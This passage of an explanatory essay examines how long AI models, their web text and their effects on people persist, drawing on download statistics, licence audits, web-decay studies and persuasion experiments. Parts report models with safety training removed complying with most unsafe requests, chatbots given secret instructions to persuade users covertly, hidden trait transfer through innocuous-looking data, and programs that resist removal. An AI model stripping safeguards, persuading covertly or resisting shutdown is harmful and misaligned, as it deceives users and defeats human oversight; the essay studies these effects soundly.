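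The filter also misses old models that people have re-uploaded. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, appears twice among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, because new pages gave it new creation dates. Together the two pages had 3.5% of the downloads of that year's models, compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single entry.

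### How fast use fades

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long types of model stay in use, but not individual models. Before generative models took over, text encoders, which sort or index text instead of writing it, made up most downloads. Researchers labelled 2,875 of the most popular models by type, and text encoders' share of the downloads fell as follows.

| Period | Text encoders' share of downloads |
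|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2022 | 76.8% |
| 2023 | 43.4% |
| 2024 | 37.7% |
| 2025, to August | 32.8% |

The drop to 2023 corresponds to a half-life of about two years, if the first period is centred one and a half to two years earlier. From 2023 to 2025, the half-life is about five years. The decline is fast at first and then slower, as with carbon dioxide, so no single lifetime describes the whole decline.

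A single model probably falls out of use faster than its type, because a newer model of the same type can replace it. A reasonable guess is that a popular open-weight model loses half its share of downloads within two years and keeps some users for much longer, but the evidence for this is weak. The figures are shares of a growing total, so encoder downloads may have risen even as their share fell. Tracking individual models past their first year, with automatic downloads removed, would give a better estimate.

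Even an exact figure for downloads would not tell us how many copies people keep. Downloads are a flow, like emissions, and copies are a stock. Suppose a model starts with 10,000 downloads a month, and that the rate then decays with a lifetime of 6 months. Suppose also that each download becomes one copy, and that owners keep their copies for 36 months on average, deleting them at a constant proportional rate. After t months the number of copies is

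10,000 × [exp(−t/36) − exp(−t/6)] / (1/6 − 1/36).

| Months after release | Downloads per month | Copies kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,350 | 41,800 |
| 24 | 180 | 35,600 |
| 48 | 3 | 19,000 |

After two years, downloads have fallen by 98%, but the number of copies is only 15% below its peak. A sharp fall in downloads therefore doesn't mean that the model has almost disappeared.

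Real download counts can also overstate or understate how much a model is used. A test server may download a model every day and delete it each time, while a company may download it once and install it on a thousand machines. The Hugging Face record also leaves out models that disappeared from the site or became private before the researchers collected the data, which are the models a regulator would most want to trace after a recall.

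### Derivatives and their restrictions

When OpenAI retires a hosted model, the versions that customers have trained further stop working the same day. Derivatives of an open-weight model keep working if the original is withdrawn. *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, often to run on smaller computers, account for over 22% of recent downloads. Many people therefore never visit the original publisher's page and would not notice if it closed.

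Publishers often attach conditions to an open-weight model, such as a ban on certain harmful uses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked whether these conditions carry over to models derived from the original. They collected 2.14 million public model pages from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified just over a million links between a model and its direct parent. They then selected 1,916 original models whose pages carried such restrictions and looked for the restrictions on the pages of 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

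The share of descendants that still displayed restrictions halved every 1.31 generations. On the fitted curve, the share is 59% after one generation, 20% after three and about 2% after seven. How long this half-life lasts in calendar time depends on how quickly developers build on each other's work. If each generation takes six months, the half-life is about eight months, but a busy community could produce several generations in a week.

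Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public pages which conditions apply to a model. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original, for over half at some of the next few steps, and for 9% at seven steps. They call seven steps the governance horizon, because at least 80% of models beyond it lack enough evidence for a decision.

An automatic classifier identified the pages that carried restrictions. Human checks found that 96% of the pages it flagged did carry them, and that it flagged 91% of the pages it should have. These errors are too small to explain such a steep decline. The larger limitation is that the audit measured only what pages display, and developers may ignore a licence they copied or still be bound by one they forgot to copy.

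Open communities can avoid some of the loss. Xu and colleagues compared the models with packages of Python code, where a machine-readable file lists each package's licence and the other packages it needs. Licence restrictions weakened over the first few steps there too, but did not collapse further down the chain. The comparison is loose because it measures how strict a licence is, not whether a notice survives. For models, a rule that derivatives inherit their parent's conditions would achieve little without near-complete enforcement, since many families begin with a model that states no conditions. Requiring every publisher to make a declaration worked better in the researchers' simulations, even with moderate enforcement.

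People can also remove a model's safety training after its release. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, surveyed 8,608 repositories of open-weight language models with altered safeguards and tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or help with crime. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as ones with 70 billion.

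Twenty models are a small sample of 8,608 repositories, although Sokhansanj chose them to be representative. Compliance also doesn't always mean harm, because a model can agree to help and then give useless advice. But the gap is large enough that better safeguards in the original would offer little protection once people are sharing such derivatives. The top 5% of providers supply over 60% of downloads, so closing a few accounts could sharply cut new downloads, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

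### What makes a model hard to switch off

To stop a harmful model, somebody must notice the harm, reach every running copy, and accept the consequences of shutting it down. Companies that host a model can usually reach every copy, though a few cloud companies may have to act together. Nobody can reach every running copy of an open-weight model. With either kind, people may not notice the harm in time if it builds up slowly or happens faster than they can react. The 35 seconds in Control Room begin only after a person decides to intervene or a monitoring system triggers an intervention. A program that copies itself or otherwise resists removal would be even harder to reach.

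The cost of stopping depends mostly on how much people rely on the model. For example, suppose a hospital has replaced its booking staff with an AI system, and switching it off would cost £2 million a month in cancelled appointments. If the system has a 1% chance each month of causing £100 million of harm, the expected harm is £1 million a month, and the hospital will keep it running. If the hospital had kept enough staff to reduce the cost of a shutdown to £500,000 a month, switching the system off would be the better choice. The problem is worse when the harm would fall on outsiders, because the hospital then has less reason to count it.

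This sort of reliance tends to grow while everything is going well, and it doesn't have to be economic. In November 2026 a customer on OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to keep two old speech models because "familiar voices matter".

Better and cheaper successors, however, shorten the time a model stays in use. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026 at a lower price than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and by October it was redirecting the older model's users to the new one. A successor nearly always replaces a hosted model within a couple of years, because the company needs the computers and decides when to switch users over. GPT-4o's admirers delayed its replacement but didn't prevent it.

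When a newer open-weight model replaces an older one, people use the older one less but have little reason to delete their copies. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which take up about 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each, less than many films. Even a model with 70 billion parameters needs only 140 gigabytes. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and electricity, so most stored copies are probably unused, but they cost almost nothing to keep and any of them can be run again.

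### Whether old models stop mattering

Old copies of a model should become less dangerous as defences improve, even if nobody deletes them. This is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, and a simple calculation supports it for some harms. Suppose the use of an old model falls with a lifetime of three years, and defenders halve the share of targets it can be used to attack successfully each year. The two rates add, like the sinks for methyl chloroform, giving 0.33 + 0.69 = 1.02 a year, or a lifetime of slightly under one year. After three years about 5% of the original harm remains, compared with 37% if defences had not improved.

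Improving defences can reduce the harm an old model does through worms and phishing, but they help little where the victim has no defence to improve. An image generator that could make a humiliating fake picture of a schoolgirl in 2022 can still make one, and the picture will hurt her about as much. The popularity of the new copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that many people find an old model good enough, although download counts don't show what they use it for. Owners can also make an old model more capable by training it further or connecting it to newer tools.

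Competition from better models doesn't draw away all users equally. A model might have 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 use it for something harmful that newer hosted models refuse to do. If 95% of the other users switch to newer models, the total falls by 94% to 5,950, but that still includes all 1,000 harmful users. They will switch only if a newer open-weight model, or a modified version of one, will do the same job. The old model would then matter less, but these users would have a more capable replacement.

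## How long AI outputs stay in circulation

When a company withdraws a model, the text and code the model wrote stay wherever people put them. This is easiest to study on the web, where researchers can estimate how much AI-written text is added and how quickly pages disappear. But pages that disappear often survive in archives, which developers use to train later models.

### How much new web text comes from AI

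Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to draw 10,000 addresses that the Archive had first saved that month, with at most one per site. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran the longest paragraph on each through Pangram v3, a commercial detector of AI writing. By mid-2025 the detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. This figure counts every site equally, however many readers it has.

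In the researchers' tests, Pangram made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. But they used only 20 AI-written and 20 human-written samples for each range of lengths, and a detector with a 14% error rate would still have a 5% chance of classifying all 20 samples of either kind correctly. Pages from before ChatGPT are a better check for false alarms, since people wrote nearly all of them. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a free version of Pangram flagged about 1% of such pages, and a newer commercial version flagged even fewer. False alarms therefore can't explain much of the 35%. The share of AI text that the detector misses is harder to know, particularly when someone has edited the text to sound human.

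Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. For each, they checked whether a measurable sign of the problem rose or fell with the AI share from month to month, and surveyed about 300 American adults on whether they believed it.

| Feared effect | Adults who believed it | Correlation with the AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | 61% | 0.47 | Yes |
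| Tone becomes artificially cheerful | 72% | 0.56 | Yes |
| Factual errors become more common | 75% | −0.19 | No |
| Pages link less to outside sources | 70% | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | 61% | −0.02 | No |
| Writing styles become uniform | 83% | 0.24 | No |

(For links, a negative correlation would have supported the fear.)

With so few months, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to stand out from chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on style. The two positive results are also less certain than they look, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the AI share too. Comparing pages directly helps with this second problem. AI pages scored twice as high as the others for positive sentiment and were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, although both groups had similarity scores below 0.1, where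 identical texts score 1.

Newer measurements give a similar share. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analyzed 490,000 pages from Common Crawl, another large web archive. In July 2026, 10% of all sampled pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample. AI text was about ten times as common on .com sites as on .edu and .gov sites.

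AI's share of new writing may have stopped rising for some kinds of web page. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that pieces written mainly by AI have made up about half of new articles and listicles since early 2025. The total amount of AI text on the web may still be growing, since new pages keep arriving.

### How fast web pages disappear

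To measure the loss, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, took about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them in autumn 2023. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone. If pages disappeared at a constant proportional rate, 62% survival after ten years would imply a lifetime of

τ = −10 / ln(0.62) ≈ 21 years,

and a half-life of about 14.5 years. The other years don't fit that curve.

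| Year of the saved copy | Approximate wait | Pages gone | Lifetime that would give this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 months | 8% | 6 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 10 years |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 12 years |
| 2017 | 6.5 years | 26% | 22 years |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 22 years |

As with carbon dioxide, the implied lifetime is longer when measured over a longer period, probably because the web mixes short-lived pages with durable ones. A smaller share of pages survived from 2019 than from 2017, despite being two years younger. The samples for different years must therefore contain different kinds of page, and 21 years is only a rough average.

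Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if its address returned one of a few definite errors or no valid response. A page whose owner had replaced all the text still counted as present, so the original text probably disappears faster than the addresses. New pages may also disappear faster than the table suggests, because a crawl picks up pages of all ages and is more likely to include those that have already lasted for years.

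Social media posts disappear fastest soon after they are posted. Of nearly 5 million tweets from spring 2023, 3% were gone within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. If the first day's rate had continued, 60% would have been gone within a month. About 6% of tweets disappeared and later came back, for example when a private account became public again.

Important pages probably last longer than average, because somebody pays for the site and repairs it. But even pages important enough to cite can disappear. Chapekis and colleagues found that 11% of the references on English Wikipedia pointed to pages that no longer existed, and that 54% of Wikipedia pages had at least one dead reference.

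Copying makes a bigger difference. If a false claim is on ten unrelated pages, each with an average lifetime of 21 years, the average wait until the last one disappears is 21 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 62 years. After 50 years, a single page has a 9% chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one of the ten survives is 62%. This assumes that the pages disappear independently and nobody copies the claim again. Ten copies on one site are much less durable, because they all disappear if the site closes. Closed sites accounted for more than a third of the missing pages.

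Almost all the pages in these samples date from before ChatGPT, so the 21-year figure describes human writing. AI pages could be shorter-lived. Dolezal and colleagues think money drives most of their spread, and a site set up to earn advertising income will probably close when the income stops.

### If AI writing stopped

The AI share of the whole web changes more slowly than the AI share of new pages. Let s be the AI share of all pages, q the AI share of new pages, and r the number of new pages each year as a fraction of the existing ones. If AI pages and human pages disappear at the same rate, then

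ds/dt = r(q − s).

If the AI share of new pages, q, is constant and the AI share of the whole web, s, starts at zero, then s = q × [1 − exp(−rt)], where r is the number of pages added each year as a fraction of the web. For a web of constant size with a page lifetime of 21 years, r would be 1/21, or about 5% a year. If q had been 35% since ChatGPT's release, AI pages would then have made up about 5.5% of the web by July 2026. Bestvater and colleagues found 10%, which requires an r of about 9% a year. The true value should be higher still, because q did not reach 35% until 2025. The higher r may mean that the web is growing, or that Common Crawl favours recent pages.

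If people stopped publishing AI text tomorrow, q would drop to zero and the AI share of the web would halve in about 15 years at the lower rate and 7 at the higher. At either rate, the share would fall much more slowly than models go out of service. The decline would come partly from people adding new pages, so the AI pages themselves would take longer to disappear.

### Archives and training data as banks

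Chapekis and colleagues could identify the missing pages only because Common Crawl had already saved them. A deleted page can therefore remain available to anyone who downloads the archive. An archive is somewhat like the bank of CFCs in old foam, except that training a model on the archive doesn't use any of it up.

Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, has a free archive that goes back to 2008 and holds more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes), according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). The Internet Archive has indexed over a trillion pages, according to Swan's *Epochs of contamination*. Neither archive holds every page, so some deleted pages are gone. A Common Crawl engineer told Baack that its collection is very small compared with the number of addresses that exist.

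How long a page stays online matters less for model training than how long developers keep using snapshots that contain it. A page online for one month in 2024 could still influence a model in 2034. Developers also keep their own cleaned-up copies of the archives, and correcting the original page doesn't change those copies.

Removing a passage from training data is harder than deleting the page. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found passages that a model could complete word for word, filtered them out of its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them. When the filter removed only exact matches of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), these included a gardening description of the plant bleeding heart, presumably because the data still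 held near-copies. With stricter filters, down to matches of five tokens, more and more of the passages it could still complete were just predictable patterns, which a model can continue without having seen the original. Filtering can therefore work for distinctive text if it also catches near-copies.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

Researchers can trace the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing, back more than 60 years. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The papers were in two columns, and the scanning software read straight across, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other.

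The phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate accident, since scanning electron microscopy is a real method and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The phrase became more common in the 2020s.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether AI models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and concluded that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

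The phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar by April 2025. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist had pointed it out publicly in November 2022. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024 after finding several other problems with it. The publisher MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier at first defended the wording as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, but later issued a correction.

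There is good evidence that models learned the phrase, but it is less clear how many of the papers got it from a model. The 2017 and 2019 papers can't have got it from GPT-3, and some later papers may have copied it from those earlier ones. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov told Retraction Watch that a network of fraudsters might have taken the phrase from machine-generated text and then plagiarised one another. In that case, much of the spread would have come from people copying each other.

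The scanning error did little for decades and then spread once people and models began to reuse the text, so its age at discovery is a poor guide to how fast it was fading. A simple filter could remove the phrase from training data, but it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. Screening software flags the phrase in new papers, which should slow its return to the literature. Other errors may be harder to catch, because this one was unusually easy to search for.

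### Training on AI-written text

Around 2023 and 2024, several research groups showed that models deteriorate if each generation learns only from the previous one's output, an effect called model collapse. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues illustrate it with a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of containing no red hats. A model that learns from such a sample will produce only blue hats, and the next model, learning from that output, cannot recover the red ones.

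Rare words take longer to disappear when each model trains on a larger sample. Suppose a word occurs once in every 10,000 words, and each model trains on 30,000 words. The word will appear about three times on average, and the chance that it is missing is exp(−3), or 5%. Without new human text, a word that is missing from one generation's training text is lost permanently. But if half of each generation's training text is fresh human writing, a lost word has a 78% chance of returning in the next generation. With only 10% fresh text, the chance is 26%.

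*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) used Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick* to train successive generations of very simple models that predict each word from the previous two. The first generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Later generations deteriorated by losing rare words, and fresh text from the books replaced what they had lost. Keeping all the earlier training data should also work, because the rare words would remain in it.

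The same paper repeats the main tests with a small transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, over six generations. Fresh text again stopped the decline. Keeping only the half of the output to which the model gave the highest probability made rare words disappear faster than keeping a random half. A developer who selects only typical, fluent AI text could therefore make the problem worse.

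These models are tiny, and real developers don't train on one book or throw away their old data. AI systems have also kept improving as AI text has spread across the web, which is evidence against rapid collapse. Dolezal and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the damage occurs when models learn from the output of many different models instead of their own predecessors. They expect little effect on the later stages of training, which mostly use newly made data.

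AI text may also be useful for training. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, points out that spelling and grammar checkers altered much of the web's text without obviously harming the models that learned from it. A human-only collection might contain more mistakes. A text's value for training may depend on whether it contains anything new to the model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Gambetta and colleagues in which quality and variety could decline when models trained on text they could already predict well.

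Text can also pass one model's habits to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model began to prefer owls too. The lists never mentioned owls, so filtering them by subject would not have prevented this. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model, so text from many unrelated models is less likely to produce it.

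### Flaws in AI-written code

A security flaw in software usually stays until somebody finds it, writes a fix and persuades users to install it. Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average, from roughly two in the Chromium browser to seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, so with an average of four years, about 8% of flaws would remain after ten. Some last much longer. The Shellshock flaw in the widely used program Bash went unnoticed for about 25 years, until 2014.

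AI coding tools are too new for anyone to have observed flaws of that age in their output, and short studies are misleading if they average only the flaws that have been repaired. Suppose that flaws in AI-written code also last four years on average, and that researchers follow a batch for three years. Programmers would have repaired 53% of the flaws by then, at an average age of 1.3 years, which is about a third of the true average lifetime. It is better to report the share of all the flaws that remains after a stated time.

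Flaws in AI-written code could have lifetimes longer or shorter than four years. If programmers accept code they don't fully understand, they may take longer to notice its flaws. But AI tools can also search for flaws, including old ones that people missed. Copied flaws can also outlast a repair, since fixing one project doesn't fix the same lines in another or remove them from the archives that future coding models learn from.

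### The comparison with low-background steel

Many people compare text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 the air contained traces of radioactive fallout. The traces were too faint to hurt anyone but could disturb sensitive radiation detectors, so their builders used older steel, some of it from sunken warships.

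Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, one of Burden's co-authors, thinks the analogy works because in both cases people need material from before a certain date. In *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet*, Landymore quotes him as saying that if AI text does turn out to harm models, cleaning it up would be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible". Burden and colleagues also worry about competition, because some companies collected large amounts of text before 2022 that newcomers may be unable to obtain.

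The radioactive contamination largely went away. The average yearly dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, when a treaty ended most of them, and had fallen to 0.005 by 2008, according to UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2010). Natural sources give a dose of about 2.4 millisieverts a year. New steel is now clean enough for most purposes.

Radioactive decay explains only part of this recovery. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that the dose from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, fell from 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 to 0.01 in 1999, a factor of about 700. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so decay alone would have reduced the dose only about eightfold. Most of the remaining tritium must have moved out of people's surroundings, largely into the ocean. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, rain was the main way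 that fallout from the large tests reached the ground in the United States.

AI text differs from fallout in that people are still publishing it and it doesn't decay. Cobalt-60, one of the contaminants in steel, has a half-life of 5.3 years, so a contaminated beam becomes cleaner in storage, while a saved web page from 2024 will be unchanged in 2074. Old text can be copied without limit, though, whereas old steel runs out as people use it. The software engineer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of old text, including a full copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the public-domain books of Project Gutenberg, both mentioned by Palmer in *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data*. The drawback of old text is that it contains nothing about later events.

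### Filters, dates and labels

The fallout data show that a contaminant can become harmless without decaying if something moves it out of the way. Filters could do this for AI text. Suppose 35% of a collection is AI-written, and a filter removes 90% of the AI text and wrongly removes 1% of the human text. The AI share immediately falls to about 5%, a reduction that would take decades if it depended on pages disappearing.

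Real filters may do worse. Pew Research Center ran two versions of Pangram on the same 62,370 pages. The versions agreed on 96% of the pages, but most were human-written, and those are easy to agree on. Pew's score for agreement beyond chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. If both versions flagged about the same number of pages, each flagged only about 63% of the pages the other did. A filter that caught 63% of the AI text in the example would leave an AI share of about 17%. But developers may not need a perfect filter if a modest amount of AI text does little harm.

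Dates are more dependable, provided they come from a web archive. Burden and colleagues warn that anyone can change the date on a web page. It is much harder to insert a page into an archive's 2021 snapshot years later, so a copy there is good evidence that the text existed before ChatGPT, although this check doesn't help with newer text.

For new text, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated material. Chiodo thinks labelling could help but would be difficult to enforce, and people who want to pass off AI text as human have a strong reason to remove the label. Dolezal and colleagues prefer to have people prove they wrote something by attaching a cryptographic record of its origin. Such a record is hard to forge but doesn't show whether the signer copied the words from a chatbot. This approach would also disadvantage honest writers who lack the right software.

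Filters, dates and labels do not remove AI text from circulation, so each developer has to keep using them. Rain removes fallout from the air for everyone, but one company's filtering does not change another company's training data.

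## How long AI's effects on people last

People can keep believing something they heard from a chatbot long after its developer has retired the model. They may also lose a skill by leaving the task to AI, and an employer that adopts AI may dismiss the staff who knew how to work without it. Researchers have to measure such changes again after the exposure ends to learn how long they last. Many studies measure only once, right after a conversation, so researchers know much more about the size of these effects than about their duration.

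### Political opinions a month later

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a team led by Kobi Hackenburg asked British adults to discuss political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after, and those in the first experiment did so again a month later. By then, between 36 and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

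If 40% remains after 30 days and the decay is exponential, the half-life is

30 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.40) ≈ 23 days.

The two ends of the measured range give 20 and 24 days. But two measurements can't establish that the decay is exponential, because an exponential curve can fit any two points if the second is lower than the first, and very different curves also leave 40% after a month.

| Possible course of the effect | Left after 1 week | After 1 month | After 10 months |
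|---|---|---|---|
| All of it fades with a half-life of 23 days | 81% | 40% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% fades with a lifetime of 3 days, 40% never fades | 46% | 40% | 40% |
| 65% fades with a lifetime of 14 days, 35% with a lifetime of 330 days | 74% | 40% | 14% |

Only a third measurement, preferably a much later one, can tell these curves apart.

### The same question after ten months

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in typed conversations about British policy. They contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations (median 10), and 2,782 people re-rated their opinions.

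| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift at the follow-up | Range of uncertainty at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

(The shifts are on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.)

About 14% of the AI's effect therefore remained. A half-life of 23 days would have left about 1% after five months and almost nothing after ten. Even the bottom of the uncertainty range, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect. If opinions fade in the same way in both experiments, the decay is fast at first and then slow, as with carbon dioxide, and can't be a single exponential. The last row of the earlier table fits both results, but so would many other curves. The comparison is also rough because the experiments used different AI models and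 issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuasion kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuasion did, 14% against 5%, but the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer. They had reason to expect AI persuasion to fade faster. The AI sent long messages almost instantly, which left people less chance to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

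Some effects have almost disappeared much sooner. OpenAI tested AI voice conversations about party preferences on people in US states with safe Senate seats. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the effect was 0.8% a week later.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People may talk to the same chatbot every day for years, so a single conversation is a poor test of how chatbots affect them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated exposure on 3,160 American voters. The researchers built a chatbot, which participants used for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more. During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used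 an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the campaign's effect was about 1 percentage point and the conversation's was about 21.

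Both measurements came as the exposure ended, so they don't show how long either effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. They therefore also never found out whether the open conversation's much larger effect lasted, or how much of it did.

Some evidence suggests that the covert effect faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening to discuss basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days. These groups depended on what people chose to chat about, so they may have differed in other ways. The weekly surveys also showed no build-up over the eight weeks.

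Repeated persuasion builds up only if the effect of each conversation lasts until the next. Over eight weeks, the average participant had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, usually in a sentence or two. But more frequent attempts might not have persuaded people more. Participants whose earlier chats gave the chatbot the most openings to argue its side had 2.4 times as many such conversations as those whose chats gave it the fewest, and they were no more persuaded.

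A smaller test on the same platform did produce a decay curve. For about a week in July 2026, the chatbot argued to half the participants that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The researchers measured attitudes during that time and six times afterwards.

| Weeks after the first measurement | Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Share of the first effect |
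|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.07 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 35% |
| 9 | 0.03 | 16% |

A half-life of about four weeks fits these figures well and is close to the 23 days from the British experiment. But each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so the apparent rise between the fifth and seventh weeks is probably noise. A quick drop to a steady 0.06 would fit nearly as well, because seven measurements aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve when the effect is this small.

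### Why some beliefs hold

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a chatbot can change minds for longer. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against that theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. If the effect had a half-life of 23 days, the reduction would have shrunk to about 3% by then.

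*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about its data in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers in the main analyses, with essentially the same results. Only the first of the two experiments, which had 748 participants after screening, included the two-month follow-up, so the evidence for persistence is weaker than one would expect from the full sample.

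The immediate effect has held up well. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a drop in belief of 0.38 standard deviations among 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect remained under most of the changes.

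One plausible reason that a belief about a conspiracy stays changed while an opinion about policy drifts back is that the two depend on different things. Someone who learns that a photograph was misdated has a specific reason to drop a theory, and can remember that reason. An opinion about taxes or benefits also depends on values, party loyalty and the news, which keep pushing it back towards where it was.

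The social media test offers a little support for this. By eight weeks, the overall effect had fallen to about a third of its original size, but people who had heard the one-sided case were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. That was more than half of the original effect on this question. The question concerns a belief about a fact, though the chatbot had probably made that belief less accurate. With five questions and noisy answers, the effect on one could have lasted by chance.

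The direction of the change may matter too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing political views. The chatbot made people less confident in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. It may be easier to create doubt than conviction, and people might not look for arguments that would remove the doubt.

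Harmful changes in belief can persist as well as beneficial ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which a chatbot could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase. But the researchers could correct each person because they knew whom they had misled and about what, which nobody would know after a real campaign.

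### Doctors who work with AI

Skills might fade for a different reason, lack of use. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

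| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
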